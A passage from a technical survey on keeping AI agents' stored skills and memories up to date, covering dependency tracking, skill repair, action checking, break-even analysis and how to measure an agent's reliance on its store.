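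Replaying checks can find only the problems that the checks cover. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of agents in the physical world, describes a robot's program that succeeded in 94.4% of trials in situations the robot had not practised, but in only 9% after the camera moved. The program relied on a particular camera position and never checked it. The survey also notes that one robot system tests each entry only once, when it joins the library, and that neither this system nor Voyager has a step for removing entries later.

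On a live website, some checks are also unsafe to repeat, for the same reason that free exploration is.

### Entries that depend on other entries

An outdated entry may already have influenced others. If an agent has used an old price to choose a supplier, correcting the price still leaves the choice in the store. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, deal with this by recording which entries rest on which. Their system follows these links whenever new information replaces an entry, and gives every entry one of four states:

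| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent can rely on the entry now |
| Needs verification | The entry depends on something that has changed |
| Historical only | The entry is mainly useful for questions about the past |
| Superseded | Newer information has replaced the entry |

In a version of their example, an agent has stored that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January. That fact supports a claim that the hotel suits a planned trip, and the agent used that claim when deciding to book. The agent then learns that the hotel is sold out that night.

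A language model compares the news with the stored entries and classifies it as an update to the entry about rooms, which becomes superseded. A program then follows the links and marks the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical only. Another entry about the same hotel stays active if it does not depend on the rooms being free, even if its wording is very similar.

The system never deletes entries. Retrieval favours active entries for questions about the present and replaced entries for questions about the past. The system also checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact and, if so, puts both the old and new facts in the prompt. This addresses the questions that models struggled with most in the STALE benchmark, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan after a broken leg.

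The system had the highest accuracy of the methods tested on 300 questions. The evidence that following links helps is weaker. Without that step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also made the test easier by supplying the links. Every case had the same chain of three entries, and the system never had to work out from ordinary text that a booking depended on a room being free. Wang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. It may be the hardest part in a real store, since LightMem failed on implied changes largely because it missed such connections.

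Following every link can also create unnecessary work. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) compares this approach with an older technique called early cutoff, which first recomputes only the entries that depend directly on the corrected one and goes further only if one of them changes. Suppose Hotel X raises its price by £5 but is still the cheapest in town. The entry "Hotel X is the cheapest" stays the same, so the system doesn't need to recompute the entries that depend on it. In that paper's tests, repairing every dependent entry meant recomputing an average of 10.8 entries per episode.

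### Testing what should stay the same

An edit that fixes one task can break another. To catch this, Yuan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Under Change*, introduce LifecycleSkillBench, which pairs each change in the environment with two sets of tasks. The affected tasks need a new procedure, while the protected tasks should work exactly as before. For an update at step $t$, the benchmark defines success as

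$$J_t = R_t \, K_t \, B_t \, X_t$$

Each factor is 1 if all the relevant checks pass and 0 otherwise. $R_t$ covers the affected tasks, $K_t$ the protected tasks, $B_t$ the rules the agent must obey and $X_t$ the output it must produce. The factors are multiplied together, so the update fails if any check fails. If the agent refuses to make a risky payment, for example, it obeys the rules but doesn't complete the task, so the update fails.

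Their repair method, CoordinateClosure, starts from a description of the change. In one of their examples, a payment service renames an argument and changes the unit for amounts. The method works as follows:

1. A language model proposes an edit to the call and labels it as a change to an interface, as opposed to a fact, a condition for running the skill or a policy.
2. A program follows declared links from the edited line to others that may need to change, such as the conversion of amounts and any examples that use the old unit.
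3. Fixed checks look for contradictions and return the errors to the model for repair.
4. The system runs both the affected and the protected tasks with the new version. If any of them fails or gives an unclear result, it keeps the old version.

The researchers compared CoordinateClosure with having a model rewrite the whole skill after every change, in four sequences of 16 updates. CoordinateClosure produced the expected state at all 64 steps, and rewriting did so at 56. The eight failures were a single error that lasted from step 8 to step 15. The error was also in a saved copy that the system later restored, so going back to an earlier version did not remove it. Rewriting used about 959,000 tokens and CoordinateClosure about 42,000, largely because CoordinateClosure edited only a few lines.

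These results come from small tests that the researchers also used while developing the method. The descriptions specified each change so completely that a fixed program could have made every repair. The researchers mostly checked fields in the stored state rather than running whole tasks. In one of the few full dialogues, the agent took the right actions in the database but told the customer the wrong savings amount.

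The labels on the edits helped the models get more updates right the first time. One model went from 44 to 63 correct states out of 64, and another from 49 to 55. Both reached 64 after the same automatic repair, with or without labels. The stronger reason to use the method is therefore that it limits each edit and tests the result before accepting it. Yuan and colleagues also found that lightweight consistency checks could reject bad edits before the full tests, which cut the number of test runs from 32 to 8 without changing which edits the system accepted.

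### Waiting for a failure

Some systems repair a skill when agents start to fail with it. In *OpenKAGE* (2026), a system in which a group of agents learns in an open world, each agent reviews its own skills using counts of successes and failures. It uses error messages to rewrite skills that often fail, retires those it cannot fix, and leaves working skills alone. The counts reset to zero after a rewrite, so the next day's results show whether the repair worked.

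*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a review process like the one programmers use for code. When failures recur or a skill's success rate falls, the system proposes a new version and releases it only after reviewing how it differs from the old one. Anyone can trace or reverse the change. The paper demonstrates the process on one skill and does not measure whether agents with maintained skills solve more tasks.

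Failures give the model feedback it can use to repair a skill. Guo and colleagues found that rewriting skills without any feedback tends to make them worse. But failures can be misleading when there are only a few. An agent that fails half its tasks even with a perfect skill will fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, so rewriting the skill after two failures may damage a good entry.

Counting failures also misses entries that cause no visible failure. It would not have caught the outdated Magento total, or the stale test commands that the system recorded as successes, unless someone had checked the results separately.

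### Checking the action and leaving the store alone

Chen and colleagues tried adapting the agent as it acts, without changing the store. At each step, their method, MPCR, proposes up to two candidates, which can be stored skills or ordinary actions such as clicks. It checks the current page for evidence that each candidate can work, scores the candidates and has a language model rank them. The result of the chosen action then feeds into the next decision. For example, if a skill refers to a menu that no longer exists, the agent can click the new control instead.

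The evaluation of MPCR used GPT-5 mini and a fixed library of skills that ASI had learned on the old versions of the three SkillShift-Bench sites.

| Condition | ASI | ASI's skills with MPCR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 52.8% | 56.7% | 3.9 |
| Old version, altered pages | 53.0% | 57.1% | 4.1 |
| Old version, pop-up | 26.7% | 33.2% | 6.5 |
| New version | 42.8% | 43.3% | 0.5 |
| New version, altered pages | 34.3% | 37.2% | 2.9 |
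| New version, pop-up | 17.8% | 20.0% | 2.2 |
| Average | 37.9% | 41.3% | 3.4 |

MPCR improved success in every condition, but it helped less on the new versions, where the skills were most likely to be out of date. It raised success by 3.9 points on the unaltered old version, where the skills should still have been correct, but by only 0.5 points on the unaltered new version.

Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing actions more carefully in general. Agents with MPCR also called a stored skill only 0.15 times per task, up from 0.06, so most of the actions MPCR improved were probably not skill calls. Checking actions against the page looks useful, particularly for pop-ups, but these results are weak evidence that it makes up for outdated skills.

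Chen and colleagues also analysed an idealised agent, SWOP, whose design inspired MPCR. SWOP starts with the preferences that its stored skills give it and adjusts them using a window of recent tasks, so older evidence gradually drops out. In state $\xi$, it chooses action $\omega$ with probability

$$\hat\pi(\omega \mid \xi) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(\omega \mid \xi)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat Q(\xi,\omega)}{\alpha}\right)$$

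where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original preference and $\hat Q$ is the estimated value of the action, with a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. A smaller $\alpha$ lets recent evidence override the stored preference more easily.

The analysis concerns *regret*, the total amount by which SWOP falls short of an ideal agent over $K$ tasks. The ideal agent knows how the environment behaves during each task, but it feels the same pull towards the stored preferences. Let $V_K$ be the total amount of change in the environment over those tasks. With high probability,

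$$\text{Regret}(K) \leq \tilde{O}\left(K^{2/3}(V_K+1)^{1/3}\right)$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithms. Dividing by $K$ shows that the average shortfall per task is at most about $\left((V_K+1)/K\right)^{1/3}$. If the total amount of change stays the same and the agent does eight times as many tasks, this limit halves.

The upper bound on the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero only if the total change in the environment grows more slowly than the number of tasks. A site that changes by the same amount every week does not meet this condition if the agent's weekly workload is constant. The agent may still do well there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that its average shortfall will approach zero.

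The result also assumes finitely many states and a fixed set of actions, but a website redesign often adds new controls. It requires setting the window length from the total amount of change, which nobody knows in advance on a real website. MPCR follows the general idea but does not meet these conditions, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### What each method needs

No experiment has compared these methods on the same tasks, so their gains do not show which is best. Their requirements differ more clearly.

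| Method | Description of the change | Way to run checks | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating skills from a patch | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Selective maintenance | Not needed | Needed | Not needed |
| PACMI | Needed, as new information | Not needed | Not needed |
| CoordinateClosure | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| OpenKAGE and SkillWiki | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
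| MPCR | Not needed | Needed, on the current page | Not needed |

A code repository is the easiest place to maintain a store, because its history records every change and an agent can run its tests as often as needed. A team could use the patch to find entries that might be outdated, then run affected and protected tasks before accepting an edit. This would address a weakness in the Repo2Skill-Evo setting, where agents had the patch but were not required to test the updated skills.

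An agent using a website it doesn't control usually has no description of what has changed on the site and can run only harmless checks. It can confirm that a menu still exists before following a stored procedure, and recheck the procedure if it reaches an unexpected page. For steps with lasting effects, such as placing an order, it may have to wait for a failure or ask the user. An assistant that stores facts about a person can test even less and depends on new information, which people often give indirectly.

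These methods would fail to repair some outdated entries. When an instruction file prescribes one convention and the code follows another, and both work, as in Xu and Wu's Python projects, an agent can detect the disagreement, but only someone on the team can say which one to correct.

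## When relying on a store makes an agent more or less robust

A store makes an agent more robust when its valid entries help more than its invalid ones harm. If the gains and losses are similar to those in earlier experiments, following an entry can help on average even when the entry is more likely to be wrong than right. But the balance depends on the model, the task and whether the agent can check an entry before using it, and few studies measure enough to determine it.

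### The break-even point

Suppose an agent retrieves an entry that is valid with probability $p$. Following it raises the chance of success by $g$ percentage points if it is valid and lowers it by $h$ points if it is not. Using it costs the equivalent of $c$ points either way. Its net value is

$$V = pg - (1-p)h - c$$

and the agent gains from using the entry if $p$ is above the break-even validity

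$$p^* = \frac{h+c}{g+h}$$

For example, $g$ could be 14, the gain Feng and colleagues reported from their environment maps, and $h$ could be 10, close to the worst losses Soatto found from outdated skills. If using the entry adds no overhead, the break-even validity is then 10/24, or about 42%. The two figures come from different studies with different agents and tasks, so they only illustrate the formula. The result is also sensitive to these figures. If the maps' true benefit were 5 points, the low end of the plausible range, the break-even validity would be 67%.

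Both $g$ and $h$ depend on what the agent does with an entry. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) tested agents on tasks that need a fact from an earlier session, such as a refund a customer had agreed to. When the fact had since changed, similarity search retrieved the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. An agent that ignores valid entries this often loses nearly half of their possible gain.

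Agents with no store solved none of these tasks, so a wrong entry could not lower the success rate below theirs, and $h$ is zero by that measure. But refunding the wrong amount may be worse for a shop than refunding nothing, even though each counts as one failure. Where wrong actions are expensive, $h$ should include that expense.

Using a store cost very little in these tests. On the easiest customer-service tasks, a store of facts added about \$0.0002 per session, so it would pay for itself if a completed task was worth more than that. Costs matter more when the gain is small. In the example with $g = 14$, each point of cost raises the break-even validity by about 4 points.

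A store reaches the break-even point sooner when its environment changes quickly. Suppose every entry starts valid and a fixed share of the remaining valid entries goes out of date each week. The table shows how long an unmaintained store stays worth using if $h$ is 10 and $c$ is zero.

| Entries going out of date each week | Gain of 14 points | Gain of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 43 weeks | 20 weeks |
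| 5% | 17 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 10% | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |

Real websites change less evenly, and one redesign could invalidate most of a store overnight.

Checking entries lets an agent use a much less reliable store. Suppose a check lowers the agent's score by $k$ points and always gives the right answer. The agent then keeps the gain $g$ from valid entries and avoids the loss $h$ from the rest, for a net value of $pg - k$, where $p$ is the chance that an entry is valid. With $g = 14$, $h = 10$ and $k = 2$, the agent should ignore entries with less than a 14% chance of being valid, check those between 14% and 80%, and follow those above 80% without checking. Real checks miss some bad entries, especially ones that still run without an error.

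The agent also has to estimate $p$, and the number of experiences behind an entry can be a poor guide to it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a guideline, supported by many lessons, to keep requesting pages of results until one held fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and failed a task it had solved without the store.

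### The argument that a store is only a memo

An agent can have a store full of valid entries and still be unprepared for a new case. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (April 2026), Xu and colleagues compare a store to a diary. A person who has written down a lesson without absorbing it has to look it up each time. Likewise, an agent with thousands of stored lessons starts every session with the same weights, and when it retrieves nothing useful, it is no more capable than it was before it stored them.

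They support this with a theorem about new combinations of familiar things. Suppose that $k$ drugs interact in pairs according to a rule the model has not learned. There are $N = k(k-1)/2$ pairs, and the store holds the right answer for $n$ of them. For any other pair, the model reasons from the examples it retrieves and is right with probability at most $\bar\alpha$. Its overall accuracy is then at most

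$$\frac{n + (N-n)\bar\alpha}{N}$$

so to reach an accuracy of $1-\delta$, the store needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar\alpha}{1-\bar\alpha}\,N$$

With 100 drugs there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the pairs that aren't in the store right, the store must hold 3,960 pairs to reach 90% accuracy. With 200 drugs it must hold 15,920. A model trained on examples might need far fewer pairs, because the number depends on how complicated the rule is and not directly on how many drugs there are.

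The gap exists only when $\bar\alpha$ is below the target. If the model got 80% of new pairs right, the store would need 2,475 pairs for 100 drugs, and at 90% the theorem sets no minimum. The theorem also assumes that a suitable training method exists and that the rule is simple enough to learn from few examples. If each pair's interaction were arbitrary, training would have to cover nearly all the pairs too.

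An obvious reply is that a model can work out a rule from the examples it reads, or read the rule itself. The paper's own example strongly supports this reply. Its rule is to multiply two numbers, add an unknown constant and take the remainder after dividing by a prime. One worked example reveals the constant, so a suitable learner needs very few examples, while a store of answers would need a large share of the pairs. But an agent could store the formula and the constant as one entry and calculate any answer with a short program.

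Xu and colleagues largely accept this. They write that a stored rule can generalise perfectly, and that the theorem does not apply if an agent reaches the target by reasoning from its store. In their revised version, they also withdraw an earlier claim that certain structured rules would always leave a gap. For most real tasks, then, someone has to measure $\bar\alpha$ before the theorem can be applied.

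Some evidence suggests that models can improve about as much by reading skills as by training. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max practised simulated trading tasks and wrote skills based on them. Three smaller models then either read those skills or trained on the larger model's attempts. The table shows how much each smaller model improved on its original score.

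| Model | Reading skills | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +0.27 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.03 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +1.96 | +2.19 |

These tasks did not isolate new combinations of familiar parts, so they don't test the theorem directly. Xu and colleagues propose a direct test in which an agent meets each concept separately over many sessions, then attempts tasks that combine the concepts, with and without its stored rules. They say they would give up their performance claim for any domain where a fixed model with a store consistently matched a trained model on the same budget.

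If an agent's weights stay unchanged, removing its store removes everything it has learned, however well the model reasons. This is a weakness for habits the agent needs everywhere, such as testing its work. For details such as the location of a settings page, relying on the store is closer to an advantage, because a stored entry is easier to correct after a redesign than the model's weights.

### Deciding whether to use an entry

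An agent can avoid some harm by ignoring entries it does not need. Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, a September paper, built SkillApt to learn this from experience. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra on the same tasks with and without a skill. Each pair of runs scored 1 if the model succeeded only with the skill, 0 if it succeeded only without it, and ½ if the skill made no difference. For a new task, SkillApt looks at up to five similar past tasks and calculates

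$$s = \frac{0.5 + \sum_j w_j y_j}{1 + \sum_j w_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the score of past task $j$ and $w_j$ is its similarity to the new one. The agent loads the skill only if $s$ is above ½. The researchers tested 20 skills for logic and medical calculations on 160 new tasks, after 12 paired tasks per skill.

| How the agent decides | Success | Tasks on which it loads the skill | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
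| Never loads the skill | 81.9% | 0% | 856 |
| Model judges from the task and the skill's text | 91.3% | 98.8% | 1,812 |
| SkillApt | 91.3% | 26.3% | 1,189 |

SkillApt saved tokens but did not solve more tasks than an agent that almost always loaded the skill. The token counts leave out the paired runs, which required doing each practice task twice.

A record of successes with skills is misleading because it doesn't show whether the model needed them. In the paired runs, the model solved 227 of the 240 practice tasks with the skill, but it also solved 204 of those 227 without it. The skills turned failure into success on 23 tasks and success into failure on 7. When the researchers gave SkillApt only the successes with skills, it loaded skills on 99.4% of new tasks.

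The model answered these questions directly, without acting in an environment. Paired results from a website could also go out of date along with the skill. A skill that helped on 23 tasks before a redesign might help on none afterwards, and SkillApt would keep loading it until someone collected new pairs.

Even an agent that decides to use its store can choose the wrong entry or apply the right one badly. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied selecting and using skills separately from having them. They gave two agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, pools of skills that always included the right ones for the task. When the agents only had to name useful skills, the share of correct choices fell from 70.0% to 63.7% as the pools grew from 5 skills to 100. When the agents did the tasks, the share of correct skills among those they opened fell from 29.6% to 3.3%.

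Success still rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Agents with 100 skills often opened the right one along with many others, and related skills may also have helped. But there was no comparison run without skills, so the steady success rate could also mean that the skills made little difference.

In a separate comparison of 528 matched runs, Jiang and colleagues found that skills reduced some kinds of failure but increased others. Failures in carrying out and verifying the work, such as setup errors and wrong output formats, fell from 197 without skills to 124 with them. Failures from timeouts, other limits, and misapplied or ignored guidance rose from 19 to 78. Overall success was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

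The paper also tests Gemini CLI with skills written from Codex's attempts at the same tasks. This changes the model, tools and prompting style all at once, so the test shows whether skills transfer between agent programs, not between environments. The paper charts the results without discussing them.

Other systems add an explicit decision after retrieval. *PATH-Bench* (2026) has a model keep, ignore or summarise each retrieved memory. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second agent decides when to remind the first. This worked better on average than always showing the first agent everything in memory.

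*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a detailed record of a related bug fix only when the agent is struggling. The agent starts with a short summary of the fix. It sees the detailed record for one turn, after a test or check first fails, not counting tests that the agent wrote itself. It fixed 27.6% of bugs this way, compared with 24.9% when the record stayed in view, 25.3% when the agent always got the record at its first edit, and 24.9% with no store. None of these differences is statistically significant.

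### Whether stronger models need stores less

The same experiment is the clearest evidence that a store can make a strong model perform worse. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues gave the short summaries to five models. The three weakest, which fixed at most 31.3% of the bugs unaided, gained 1.0 to 4.1 points. The two strongest, which fixed more than 47% unaided, lost 2.0 to 9.1 points, depending on how they received the memory. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. The strong models did worse even when they received the summary of the most relevant earlier fix, so poor retrieval was not the cause.

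The researchers suggest that a summary helps a weaker model find the bug but distracts a model that would have found it anyway. Each model attempted the 99 tasks only once per condition, so the individual losses are uncertain, though the pattern was consistent.

Several other sources report larger gains for weaker models. In one of Belikova and colleagues' tests, skills added 14.2 points for the small Gemma 4 E4B and 3.1 for GPT-5.4. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that relevant skills helped every model tested, and that the relative effects were larger for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) found the same tendency in several studies but warns that those studies measured gains differently.

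Jayaram and colleagues' results don't follow this pattern. Each model wrote guidelines from its own attempts at AppWorld tasks, then read all the guidelines while attempting new tasks. The last column shows the gain divided by the model's original failure rate.

| Model | No store | All guidelines | Net share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
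| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% | 19% |

GPT-5.5 gained few points because it had few failures to fix, but its failures fell by a larger proportion than gpt-oss-120b's. However, its gain of about five tasks is at the level the researchers treat as noise. The weakest model did better with fewer entries, reaching 55.4% when it received about 29 selected guidelines instead of all 199, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did best with its full set of 191.

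*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) also argues that a store can help strong models as well as weak ones. Every model improved when given an unchanged set of entries that a mid-sized model had produced. The strongest model scored highest, at 87.9 compared with 81.4 for the model that produced the entries. This shows that a strong model can use a store, but not that it gained more than weaker models, because it may have started higher.

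A stronger model probably needs less help with anything it can work out or look up, but still needs help with facts it can't learn any other way. The bug summaries mostly showed a coding agent where to look in code it could search itself. The expert skills in SkillsBench, by contrast, contained procedures the models often lacked, and they raised scores by 18 to 25 points for strong 2026 models.

$g$ can therefore fall when a developer upgrades the model, even if the environment stays the same. Partly for this reason, Osmani (2026), in *Audit your Agent files*, says a coding agent's instructions have a "half-life" and recommends periodically checking whether each one is still worth keeping. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues suggest a short trial of each new model without memory.

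### Measuring reliance

A single success rate cannot show how much an agent relies on its store or what would happen if the store stopped being useful. An evaluation needs to run the same agent with the store switched on and off in each of these settings:

| Setting | What switching the store off shows |
|---|---|
| The environment where the agent built the store | How much the store helps at home |
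| An environment the agent has not seen | Whether the entries carry over or do harm |
| The original environment, before and after a change | How much of the store's value survives |

The agent program has to stay the same as well. Jayaram and colleagues compared their system with ACE, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Their agent scored 89.3% with memory and 79.8% without it, while ACE's scored 80.4% and 72.0%. Memory added 9.5 points to one and 8.4 to the other, so most of the 8.9-point gap between the full systems came from the rest of the agent.

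Repeated runs are also necessary. Across identical runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of 168 tasks changed between success and failure, while the total number of successes barely changed. A list of tasks that a store "fixed" in one run would include many that changed by chance.

If an agent has both skills and a memory of earlier attempts, an evaluation has to vary them separately. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) does this because either one can carry a procedure into a new session, and an agent that remembers solving a task may no longer need the skill for it.

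The process-level study by Lin and colleagues, from September 2026, includes nearly the full set of comparisons. Agents worked through five simulated trading tasks and could update their stores after each one. The researchers saved a copy of the store at every stage and tested it on separate tasks, some similar to the practice tasks and others with different opponents or market information in a different form. They compared each agent with one that never learned, and with itself when it could not read its store. The table shows four of the nine methods, with results in the benchmark's own units.

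| Method | Similar tasks, compared with no learning | Shifted tasks, compared with no learning | Store on, compared with off | Improvement after a rule change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 | +1.238 | +0.284 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 | +0.414 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 | +0.005 | +0.619 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 | +0.716 |

SkillOpt and SkillGrad both did worse than an agent with no learning when conditions shifted, although a test on similar tasks alone would have made them look successful. Switching off their stores made almost no difference overall. SkillBoost's gain did depend on its store, but only about a third of that gain remained on the shifted tasks.

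In the tests behind the last column, the market followed one rule for three practice tasks and a different rule for the next two. The column shows how much the agents improved under the new rule after those two tasks, minus any change in the agent that never learned. No method's improvement was statistically significant, so the study found no reliable way for agents to replace an outdated rule.

Averages also hid some large losses. After learning unrelated tasks, SkillOpt's agent got worse at an earlier one in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the agent that never learned (23.6%). But when it did get worse, it lost 5.6 units on average, compared with 3.1 for the agent that never learned. Judging robustness therefore requires looking at those worst cases as well as the mean.

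Trading simulations with five practice tasks are very different from a company's website or code repository. SkillShift-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, uses more realistic sites. Running it without the skills as well would show how much of the fall in success on the new versions of the sites came from stale skills.
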